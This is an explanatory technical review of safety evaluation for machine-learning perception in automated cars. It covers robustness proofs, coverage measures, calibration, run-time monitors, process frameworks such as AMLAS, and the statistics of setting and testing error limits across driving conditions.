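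The results depend heavily on the rule that selects the relevant objects. Kaul and colleagues first used a cautious rule, which keeps every object that could reach the car, and counted 2,946 critical misses by three detection systems in the nuScenes recordings. A stricter rule, which predicts only one path for each vehicle, reduced the count to 47. The cautious rule ignores lanes and road boundaries, and about 90% of the missed cars it classed as critical were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The stricter rule may exclude collisions that a sudden manoeuvre would cause.

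Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their scores for finding failures worth investigating, not for safety certification. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a joint score for objects and lanes, also states that its score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

Unweighted scores also depend on a choice of which objects matter. According to *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023), most evaluations already select relevant objects by arbitrary rules, such as a maximum distance or visibility to a human. An assessor can at least challenge the selection if the rule is explicit. For instance, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safety distance, and also estimates the impact speed of a possible collision.

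A strict rule for each detection can be simpler than a weighted average. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) defines a pedestrian detection as safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. A developer could satisfy this rule by enlarging every box, but the car would then brake for pedestrians well clear of its path. Any rule that rewards caution therefore also needs a limit on false or oversized detections.

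### Robustness

A network is robust on an image if small changes to the image leave its answer unchanged. For an image x and a limit ε, this means:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

A network's robustness on an image is measured by the largest ε for which no change to the image of size ε or less alters the network's answer. Testers can search for a change that does alter it. Finding one shows that the network is not robust to changes of that size, but finding none doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better search might still succeed.

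Verification programs can prove that no such change exists. A typical program calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron can reach across all permitted versions of the image. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program divides the permitted versions into smaller groups and repeats the calculation until it has a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

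*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between such programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works in roughly this way. Despite years of progress, the organisers still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

Size is one obstacle to verification. The object-detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a much reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 and images of 52 by 52 pixels. A camera image of 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 340 times as many pixels. The required property is also modest. At least one box must still identify the same object with enough confidence, but extra false boxes are allowed.

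Time is also a constraint. The contest allows at most six hours for each set of problems, for example 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. At that pace, a test on 10,000 images could take 25 days on one machine. A developer must also decide how to treat images on which the program runs out of time. If a program proves robustness for 900 of 1,000 images, finds a counterexample for 30 and runs out of time on 70, the network scores 90% if the tester counts unresolved images as failures, but 97% if the tester leaves them out.

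Even a proof can depend on the computer, because many verification programs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while a real network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues found no definition of a valid counterexample that works for borderline cases on every implementation, so they fixed the software versions and accepted deviations of up to 0.0001 in the network's output without penalty. A carmaker would similarly have to specify which software and chip a robustness criterion applies to.

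A network that never reports a stop sign is perfectly robust, even though it is wrong whenever there is one, so a tester should count only images on which the answer is both stable and right. The permitted changes may also have little to do with driving. A limit on the change in each pixel covers slight sensor noise, but a branch in front of a sign changes some pixels completely. The contest compares verification programs and provides no evidence that networks robust at a larger ε cause fewer accidents.

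A robustness proof is more useful when engineers know how large a disturbance can be. If a camera's noise never changes a pixel by more than a known amount, a proof that covers changes up to that amount rules out noise as a cause of errors on the tested images. Burton includes robustness to lighting changes, sensor noise and attacks among the properties that a safety requirement can cover. Even a proof for every test image does not establish how the network responds to other images.

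### Coverage of the network's neurons

Software engineers measure how much of their code a test executes. The 2017 paper "DeepXplore" applied the same idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level for at least one test input. If a test suite activates 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons, its coverage is 90%.

Researchers have since developed many variants, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts neuron outputs that fall outside the expected range, and a third compares neuron outputs on test inputs with those on the training data.

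Reaching a neuron-coverage threshold such as 90% is weak evidence that the tests find faults, although such a threshold is easy to specify. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs to increase coverage. Test suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural, and skewed the network's predictions towards certain answers. Henriksson and colleagues also object that artificial images that increase coverage need not resemble the unfamiliar images that a car encounters on the road.

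More recent criteria are meant to describe neurons' behaviour in greater detail. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC is unsuitable as a pass/fail criterion because adding tests can reduce the measured variation. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

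Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to ignore any test that would lower the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the score is 100 if the two extreme tests come first and 62.5 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing only the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when the network is 90% covered or when to stop testing.

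Simple neuron coverage avoids these problems, since it never falls when a tester adds inputs and cannot exceed 100%, but it still has the weakness that Harel-Canada and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues see a use for NLC in guiding programs that generate new tests, because these programs can seek a higher score without a fixed target. The resulting tests can find real errors, but the evidence is then those errors, not the coverage score.

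One early criterion is harder to apply to larger networks. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a network with ten times as many neurons needs a hundred times as much.

Input coverage may be more informative than neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues report that input domain coverage, which measures combinations of features in the test images, correlates strongly with fault detection. A separate network extracts these features automatically, so they may not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise, such as rain or darkness.

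### Coverage of the ODD

For the operational design domain, engineers usually choose the features themselves. Two published lists can serve as a starting point, ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883, both of which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites. A very small table for a stop-sign detector might look like this:

| Feature | Values | Number |
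|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Road | City street, country road, motorway exit | 3 |
| View of the sign | Clear, partly hidden, mostly hidden | 3 |

The table has 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 108 combinations. Adding five features with three values each would raise the number to 26,244. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires 299 signs, so testing every combination separately would require about 32,000 signs for the small table and 7.8 million for the larger one.

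Testers can reduce the work by covering only pairs of values, such as fog with night or snow with a partly hidden sign. The small table has 63 pairs, and 12 well-chosen test conditions include all of them. But those 12 conditions cover at most 48 of the 135 combinations of three values. If the detector fails only when fog, darkness and a partly hidden sign coincide, a test that covers every pair may miss the failure.

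*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a study of aviation systems, distinguishes between complete and representative datasets. A dataset is complete if it contains the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative if each combination occurs as often as it does in operation. A complete dataset can therefore still misrepresent conditions on the road. Most research addresses completeness, and according to the study, no comprehensive process yet meets the European aviation regulator's demands for both.

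A test set needs to be representative because the failure rate depends on the mix of conditions. If fog accounts for a quarter of the test images but only 2% of driving, a detector that misses more signs in fog will have a higher miss rate in the test than on the road. A tester can correct the average by weighting the miss rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in driving, if someone has measured it.

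ODD coverage shows how widely a reported miss rate applies, not how well the network performs. Test data could cover all 108 combinations while the detector failed in every one. A criterion should therefore combine coverage with miss rate, for example by setting a maximum miss rate and a minimum number of signs for every condition.

A test can cover every listed condition and still miss an unlisted one that causes an accident, such as a sticker or a reflection. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that carmakers commonly use classification trees, which divide inputs into categories and subcategories, but argues that an operational design domain is too complex for tree-like structures.

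*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measurements of coverage proposed by De Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving fits the list of scenario categories. If 5% of the driving fits none of the categories, the list is incomplete. The second measurement can reveal situations that engineers did not think of, but only if the test cars encountered them.

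### Uncertainty and run-time monitors

A detector's confidence score is useful for safety only if it reflects the chance of being right. As Burton explains, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. A network that meets this condition at every score is calibrated. A common measure of calibration sorts the detections into groups by score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

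calibration error = Σ (share of detections in the group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

If 1,000 detections have scores around 0.8 and only 700 are correct, the gap between score and accuracy for that group is about 0.1. A developer could require the average gap across groups, called the calibration error, to be below, say, 0.02. But a poor detector can still meet this requirement, since one that gives every detection a score of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero if half of its detections are correct.

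Calibration can be measured only for objects that the detector reports, because a missed pedestrian has no confidence score. Testers therefore need to examine what happens when the car acts on the scores.

**Rejecting uncertain detections.** Suppose a detector reports 900 real objects and 100 false ones, and misses another 100 real objects. Rejecting its least certain detections removes 50 of the false objects and 45 of the real ones. Precision rises from 90% to 94.5%, but recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

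*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) derives conditions for when this exchange is worthwhile. Precision does not fall as long as the rule removes at least as large a share of the false detections as of the correct ones. The condition is stricter for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

(1 − i) · (FD + CD + MD) ≤ m · FD

CD, FD and MD are the numbers of correct, false and missed detections before rejection. The rule keeps a share i of the correct detections and removes a share m of the false ones. In the example, the left side is 0.05 · 1,100 = 55, so the rule would have to remove at least 55 false detections to keep the F1 score from falling, but it removes only 50.

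The F1 score gives missed and false objects equal weight, which may be wrong for a particular vehicle. Patel and Jung point out that a missed object can be more hazardous than a wrong detection that the software accepts. They therefore call for a second target alongside the limit on wrong detections, requiring that detections of a minimum share of the annotated cars reach the software that plans the vehicle's movement.

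Other methods are designed to detect images that differ from the training data. Henriksson and colleagues tested three of them on four networks trained to classify small photographs into ten categories. When set to reject 95% of the images from a different collection, Tiny ImageNet, the methods also rejected 46% to 72% of the images of the kind the networks were trained on, depending on the network and method.

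Such a monitor would be almost useless if unfamiliar images were rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar and the monitor rejected 95 of them, along with 46% of the rest, about 98% of its warnings would concern familiar images. Results also varied with the type of unfamiliar input, so a developer cannot assume that a monitor tested on one kind of unfamiliar image will recognise another. They varied with the network too. When set to catch 95% of random-noise images, one method rejected 0.5% of familiar images with one network and more than 99% with another.

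Some newer methods compare groups of images instead of judging single ones. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML to monitor a network that reads traffic signs. SafeML measures the statistical distance between live and training data. For each of three colour channels, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if both came from the same distribution. If any p-value is 0.01 or lower, the car treats the sign as unreliable and falls back to simpler cruise control.

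This threshold has a clear statistical meaning, but it limits false alarms, not missed errors. With three channels, the monitor may reject up to 3% of familiar inputs. At 30 checks per second, that could mean nearly one false alarm per second unless the car reacts only after several warnings.

A more basic problem is that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and recommends judging monitors by how many of the network's wrong outputs they detect. Testers should still report results separately for different threats, such as fog, an overturned truck, an animal that the network has no category for, or a deliberate attack, because a monitor that handles one may fail on another.

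A run-time monitor can check the network's output against a safety rule while the car is driving and warn when the output breaks it. The same rule can serve as a pass/fail criterion before release. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses such a rule for a pedestrian detector. While a pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

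The monitor was tested in 200 simulated scenarios. It raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary ones. In the 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated its safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as another kind of object, such as a statue, an error the monitor's rule did not cover.

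The 94% detection rate is unsurprising, because Yang and Wang identified the detector's failures largely by the same rule that the monitor enforces. The rate is also based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could be as low as 79% at 95% confidence. For false alarms, they calculate an upper limit of 3.6% of ordinary runs. If each alarm triggered an emergency stop, a monitor at that limit would stop the car unnecessarily in about one of every 28 ordinary runs.

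More test runs could narrow these limits, and engineers can add rules for the errors that a monitor missed. But a monitor that receives only the network's output cannot directly detect a pedestrian missing from that output. It needs another source of information, such as an earlier frame or a second sensor. The safety measurement should therefore cover the network, the monitor and the car's reaction together.

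### Process evidence

A developer can also present evidence of careful work. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such an argument. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, summarise its six stages:

1. **Safety scoping:** describe the system and its surroundings, and assign safety requirements to the ML component.
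2. **Safety requirements:** translate them into requirements for the model, such as acceptable levels of missed and false detections.
3. **Data management:** specify and justify the data for training and testing.
4. **Model learning:** train the model, and record the design decisions and internal test results.
5. **Model verification:** test the model against its safety requirements.
6. **Deployment:** integrate the model, test the whole system and record erroneous behaviour.

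Each stage produces evidence and a written argument based on a template. If the model fails verification, the developers may have to return to an earlier stage, for example to collect more data.

AMLAS is most specific about data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For a system that classifies skin lesions, an accuracy requirement might be that at least three experts check each label and choose "cancerous" when in doubt. A relevance requirement might be that the training images come from the camera model used in the finished product. An assessor can verify both requirements without running the network.

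The thresholds in the second stage have to come from outside the method. In AMLAS, the system's safety requirements are assumed to be correct, and the evidence for them belongs elsewhere in the safety case. Imrie and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and demonstrate it on a small simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Those numbers come from knowledge of the task and a hazard analysis, and another project's team would choose its own.

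*DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023) sets out a comparable guideline for suppliers in the American car industry, written for a joint research organisation of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. Under it, suppliers should document the component's purpose, data, training and tests. The tests should include the converted code that runs in the car, because conversion can change a network's behaviour. Suppliers should also explain how they derived any target values, but the carmaker sets the targets that the component must meet.

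In one sample specification, a camera must detect vehicles up to 100 metres away, with motion blur below 20 pixels and at least 0.1 lux of light. The sample sets these conditions but no maximum miss rate, so a supplier could document everything Li and colleagues ask for and still deliver a detector that misses too many vehicles.

*DL-SPICE* also contains no data on whether components developed under it fail less often. Reviewers can still find errors that don't show up in a test score. If annotators never label wheelchair users in the training or test data, a network can ignore them and still have perfect recall. A reviewer who reads the labelling instructions may notice the omission before any test reveals it.

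## How much data does a pass need, and does it hold in other conditions?

A detector that passes a test in dry weather may fail the same test in rain, and a tester needs enough separate rain recordings to find out. Patel and Jung studied both problems using detectors that find cars in laser-scanner data from two public research datasets, KITTI and nuScenes.

### A limit on wrong detections

Each detector consists of four neural networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values. The detector reports a car where at least three of the four place matching boxes. It also calculates two measures of uncertainty. One rises as the networks disagree more about the box's position and size, and the other rises as they give lower confidence that an object is there. The software rejects every detection above a cut-off on one of these measures and passes the rest to the planner,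 which decides the vehicle's path and speed.

The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames. If one frame has 10 accepted detections and another has 2, with 1 wrong in each, the shares are 10% and 50%. Their average is 30%, although only 2 of the 12 detections are wrong. Patel and Jung set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before they computed any results. They also tried 5% and 10%, to see at which limits the data would give a clear answer.

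### Choosing the cut-off

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure for choosing such a cut-off from recorded data. It works with any trained model and requires no retraining. Patel and Jung apply it as follows:

1. List the candidate cut-offs in advance, from the strictest to the loosest.
2. For the strictest candidate, calculate a p-value from the share of wrong detections in the data. The p-value is an upper limit on the chance of a result this good if the true share were above the limit.
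3. If the p-value is at most 5%, the candidate passes, and the tester moves on to the next one.
4. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and use the last one that passed. If the strictest candidate fails, the procedure returns no cut-off.

Suppose the limit is 10%, the tester has 1,000 independent frames, and the first three candidate cut-offs give shares of 4%, 7% and 9%. The first two pass, but the third fails even though 9% is below the limit, because a detector with a true share of 10% would score 9% or lower roughly one time in six. The tester therefore uses the second cut-off.

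Testing the candidates in a fixed order requires less data. A tester who tried 100 candidates in any order would have 100 chances of a lucky pass, and under the simplest correction each candidate would need a p-value of at most 0.05%. At a 1% limit, that takes at least 757 frames without an error. With a fixed order, the procedure can choose a bad cut-off only if the first bad candidate on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The tester therefore needs no correction, and 299 error-free frames can be enough.

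The guarantee covers only data like those used for the selection. A cut-off chosen on clear days has no guarantee in rain.

### Three possible outcomes

Patel and Jung test a cut-off in another condition by leaving it unchanged and calculating a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. They compare near cars with far cars, clear weather with rain, and one dataset and its detector with the other dataset and its detector.

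| Outcome | Confidence interval | Example with a 1% limit | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does not exceed the limit | 0.2% to 0.8% | Use the cut-off, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | 1.5% to 3% | Choose a new cut-off, restrict the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere in the car |
| Not determined | Contains the limit | 0.4% to 2.1% | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

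The third outcome is useful because an ordinary pass/fail rule does not distinguish a bad detector from a test that is too small. The detector should not be released in either case, but a bad detector needs to be improved, while a small test needs more recordings.

The formula for a test without failures, also used in road testing, gives the minimum data needed to show that a detector meets a limit. Testing needs more data than selecting because the upper end of the confidence interval may fall below the true value only 2.5% of the time.

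| Limit | Independent units to select a cut-off | Independent units to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These minimums apply to each condition separately and assume that no unit contains a wrong detection. The tester has to use different data for the two steps, so a 1% limit requires at least 667 error-free units per condition. A safety argument that relies on several conditions needs more data for each one. With ten conditions, the tester has to divide the permitted error probability by ten, which raises the testing minimum at 1% from 368 to 597 units per condition.

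### Frames or whole recordings?

The 6,019 nuScenes frames that Patel and Jung used provide less evidence about a 1% limit than 6,019 independent frames would, because they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The frames are half a second apart, so a detector that mistakes a hedge for a car in one frame will probably repeat the error in the next, just as a network can miss the same "No Entry" sign in successive images. KITTI's 3,769 frames also come from a small number of drives, 45 in total.

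Dividing frames at random is also a problem because the cut-off may be selected using one frame and tested on a neighbouring frame that is nearly identical. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence.

Patel and Jung ran the evaluation twice, with 240 outcomes each time. When they counted each frame as a unit, 168 outcomes were decisive, meaning "applicable" or "not applicable". When they counted each whole recording as a unit, only 5 were decisive, all of them "applicable" on nuScenes at the exploratory 10% limit. The 150 nuScenes scenes are too few even to select a cut-off for a 1% limit. For rain, there are only 9 to 12 scenes for selecting a cut-off and 9 to 12 for testing it, too few to show that the detector meets even a 10% limit.

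*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also treats the scene as the unit, calculating confidence intervals for the same 6,019 frames by repeatedly drawing 150 whole scenes. This may waste some information, because a car can pass several unrelated vehicles in a 20-second scene. But counting scenes may still overstate the amount of independent data, because some nuScenes scenes come from one continuous drive and share the same day and weather.

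A tester can also include doubt about whether the tests are independent in the calculation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does for automated cars. One surprising result is that a record with some failures can eventually bring confidence in a low failure rate close to 100%. A plausible reason is that scattered failures are evidence against the worst case, in which failures are rare but come in long runs.

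Counting by recording supports almost no conclusions, so the findings below are based on counting by frame. They show what can go wrong, but their error probabilities are not guaranteed.

### Meeting the limit by rejecting most cars

At the 1% limit, cut-offs that remained "applicable" in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The detector met the limit largely by reporting very little. A frame with no accepted detections counts as error-free, so if a cut-off leaves detections in fewer than 1% of frames, the detector meets the limit even if every detection is wrong.

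Cut-offs that Patel and Jung tested in the condition used to select them did little better, with a median of at most 33%, so the change of condition was not the main cause. The percentages also exclude cars that the four networks had already missed. On nuScenes, the detector found about 40% of the annotated cars before any rejection, so keeping 29% of those would pass only about 12% of the annotated cars to the planner. The corresponding figure on KITTI is about 25%.

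Production detectors may do much better, since Patel and Jung trained their nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time. But any detector can meet a limit on wrong detections this way unless it must also meet Patel and Jung's second target, on missed cars.

### A good quality score despite more errors

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

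With a cut-off selected in clear weather at the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections for one uncertainty measure rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have missed this problem, because the score was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain.

Part of the reason is that AUROC does not depend on the proportion of detections that are wrong before the cut-off is applied, which rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain. For example, a cut-off that removes 90% of the wrong detections and 40% of the correct ones would leave 7.6% of the accepted detections wrong if 33% were wrong at first, but 10.8% if 42% were, although it separates right from wrong equally well in both cases. In rain, the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames, which raised the average further. These results come from only 24 rain scenes,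 which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause. At the 1% limit, none of the cut-offs carried over from clear weather to rain was "not applicable".

The score was even more misleading when the detector changed from the nuScenes one to the KITTI one. The AUROC of the other uncertainty measure rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but the cut-off from nuScenes exceeded the 1% limit on KITTI in all five random splits of the data. The two detectors' uncertainty values fall in different parts of the scale. The median uncertainty of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a cut-off of 0.2 would reject more than half of them on nuScenes and accept more than half on KITTI.

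On KITTI, AUROC did fall with distance, from 0.915 for near cars to 0.845 for far ones, while the proportion of wrong detections rose from 34% to 76%. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing uncertainty measures, but a pass/fail criterion has to limit the errors themselves.

### A separate estimate for each situation

Patel and Jung leave open how often each condition occurs on the road. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a method that includes these frequencies. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and count the detector's successes and failures in each. The data can come from tests or from "shadow mode", in which a network runs in a car without influencing its driving.

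For each situation, they estimate recall from these counts with the formula that Werling and colleagues use for their three sensors, applied to the objects found instead of those missed. They also calculate an uncertainty, which falls from 1 towards 0 as data accumulate:

uncertainty = 2 / (found + missed + 2)

If there is no data for a situation, its estimated recall is 50%. The method weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs and adds up the results. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80% probability that the weather is clear and a 20% probability that it is raining, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in clear weather and 0.2 of a miss in rain.

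In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials, and those for rare situations remained more uncertain. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a camera-based detector, YOLOv12, on the validation images of BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
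|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall estimate of 65.3% looks very precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, but it doesn't show what recall is in fog. The data include only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so recall in those conditions could plausibly lie anywhere between about 10% and 44%. Even the top of that range is well below the pooled estimate.

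Weighting the situations by how often they occur left the average at 65.3%, because the frequencies came from the same images as the detections. The uncertainty of that average rose about 21-fold, because the method also accounts for situations with little data and for uncertainty in the frequencies. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty rose 15-fold to 25-fold.

Even this larger uncertainty is probably too small. Herd and colleagues count each person as an independent trial, but people in the same image share the same fog, light and camera, so the 22 people in fog may amount to only a handful of independent trials. The method also treats a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as a close, fully visible one.

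Wrong labels can badly distort estimates for rare situations. If 1% of the people seen on clear days were wrongly labelled as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall for that fog would rise from 25% to about 51%. Herd and colleagues' formula would also lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, because the method would count the mislabelled people as real evidence. Herd and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their own experiments that such mistakes blur the differences between situations without producing overconfident estimates.

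### When the average meets the limit and rain does not

Take an invented pedestrian detector that may miss at most 5% of pedestrians. Each encounter in the test comes from a separate drive:

| Weather | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,800 | 36 | 2% |
| Rain | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Total | 2,000 | 66 | 3.3% |

The detector passes on average, but in rain it misses three times as many pedestrians as the pass criterion allows. Chance does not explain either result, because the upper 95% confidence limit for the overall miss rate is about 4% and the lower limit for rain is above 10%.

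If a share r of encounters happens in rain, the average miss rate is:

2% · (1 − r) + 15% · r

It reaches the 5% limit when r is about 23%.

Whether the detector should pass depends on what the limit is meant to protect. Salay and colleagues treat the vehicle's limit as a risk budget that developers can distribute over conditions. This fits an acceptance criterion for the total number of accidents, because a high miss rate in a rare condition hardly changes the total. Patel and Jung instead require the detector to meet the target in every condition of the ODD. As long as driving in each condition resembles the recordings, a detector that meets the target in clear weather and in rain also meets it for any mixture of the two, so developers don't need to know how often it rains.

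A limit for every condition is safer but requires far more data, and it may be stricter than the car needs. A developer could limit both the average and the individual conditions, for example by requiring a miss rate of at most 5% on average and at most 10% in any single condition. The invented detector would then fail because of its miss rate in rain. Even if the limit applies only to the average, the developer has to report the weakness in rain under the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins lists, and the vehicle's developers can then exclude rain from the ODD.

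### Where the frequencies come from

The supplier of a detector rarely knows where the finished car will drive. Patel and Jung make the vehicle manufacturer responsible for specifying how often each condition occurs, and for setting the limit. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather services for data on rain, visibility and sunlight, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of other vehicles.

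These figures need to be converted, because they give the share of hours with rain and the calculation requires the share of encounters that happen in rain. If it rains 10% of the time but half as many people walk outside when it does, only about 5% of pedestrian encounters happen in rain. Salay and colleagues point out that heavy rain or snow is more likely in scenarios that involve a slippery road, so a developer cannot always use the same figure for every scenario.

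The frequencies of driving conditions are estimates too. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares test scenarios with real driving conditions and gives its results as ranges, because the true mixture of conditions can't be known from limited data. Using ranges would also help with the invented detector. If rain accounts for 8% to 25% of encounters, the average miss rate is between 3.0% and 5.3%, so the tester cannot say whether the detector meets the 5% limit.

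Dividing the input space more finely makes it harder to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses many small cells, 62,500 in one simple example, and weights each cell's failure rate by that frequency. The paper acknowledges that estimating these weights may take a large amount of operational data.

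### Rare conditions

A rare condition can dominate the result simply because few data exist. Salay and colleagues calculated the risk that a laser-scanner detector misses a stopped car ahead in at least 14 of up to 55 frames. They separated crowded scenes, which made up 3.5% of their data, from ordinary ones:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
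| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting probability of a dangerous sequence | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Share of the total risk | 11% | 89% |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, yet crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk. The test included only 67 crowded frames, so the upper limit on their miss rate is far above the observed 4.5%, and requiring 14 misses magnifies the difference. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same observed miss rate, crowded scenes would have contributed only about 1% of the total. The calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, which Salay and colleagues concede is wrong for unusual cars.

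In such a case, a developer gains more from recording crowded scenes than from improving the network. Patel and Jung also recommend recording rare conditions more often than they occur on the road. If fog makes up 1% of driving, a fleet that records at random needs about 36,800 recordings to collect 368 in fog, while a team that goes out on foggy days needs only 368. The tester then has to weight fog at 1% when calculating the average.

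For some conditions, even a targeted search finds almost no examples. In BDD100K, Herd and colleagues found only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is 0%, while their formula gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. Neither number is a sound basis for a decision. If the limit applies to the average miss rate, the developer can assume that the detector always fails in the condition. For a condition that accounts for 0.1% of encounters, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average. If the limit applies to every condition separately, the result is "not determined", and the developer has to protect the car by other means or exclude the condition from the ODD, which works only if the car can recognise the condition.

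### Testing again after retraining

A retrained network needs new test results in every condition, even if its average score has improved. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that networks differing only in the random starting values of their training did almost equally well on the ordinary training task, but their performance on corrupted images differed substantially. Retraining a detector with more data changes far more than the starting values.

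Patel and Jung's comparison of datasets supports the same conclusion. Their two detectors had the same basic network design but different training data and settings. A cut-off that suited one let through too many errors with the other. The sensor and the roads also differed, so the retraining may not be the only cause. Still, a developer should select the cut-off again after each retraining.

In Salay and colleagues' safety argument, a new network can be tested without more driving. Only the measured error rates change. The list of dangerous situations, their frequencies and the test recordings stay the same, so a computer can run the new network on the old recordings and recalculate the risk. The whole vehicle is harder to retest. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version that was on the road, so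 every new version needs some road testing.

Test drives in one set of conditions may still support a safety claim about another. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence from winter driving supports the claim that the same car fails in at most 1 of 1,000 summer scenarios. They assume 80% confidence beforehand that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this lower bound to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little because the assumptions, including the 90% confidence, limit how high the bound can go.

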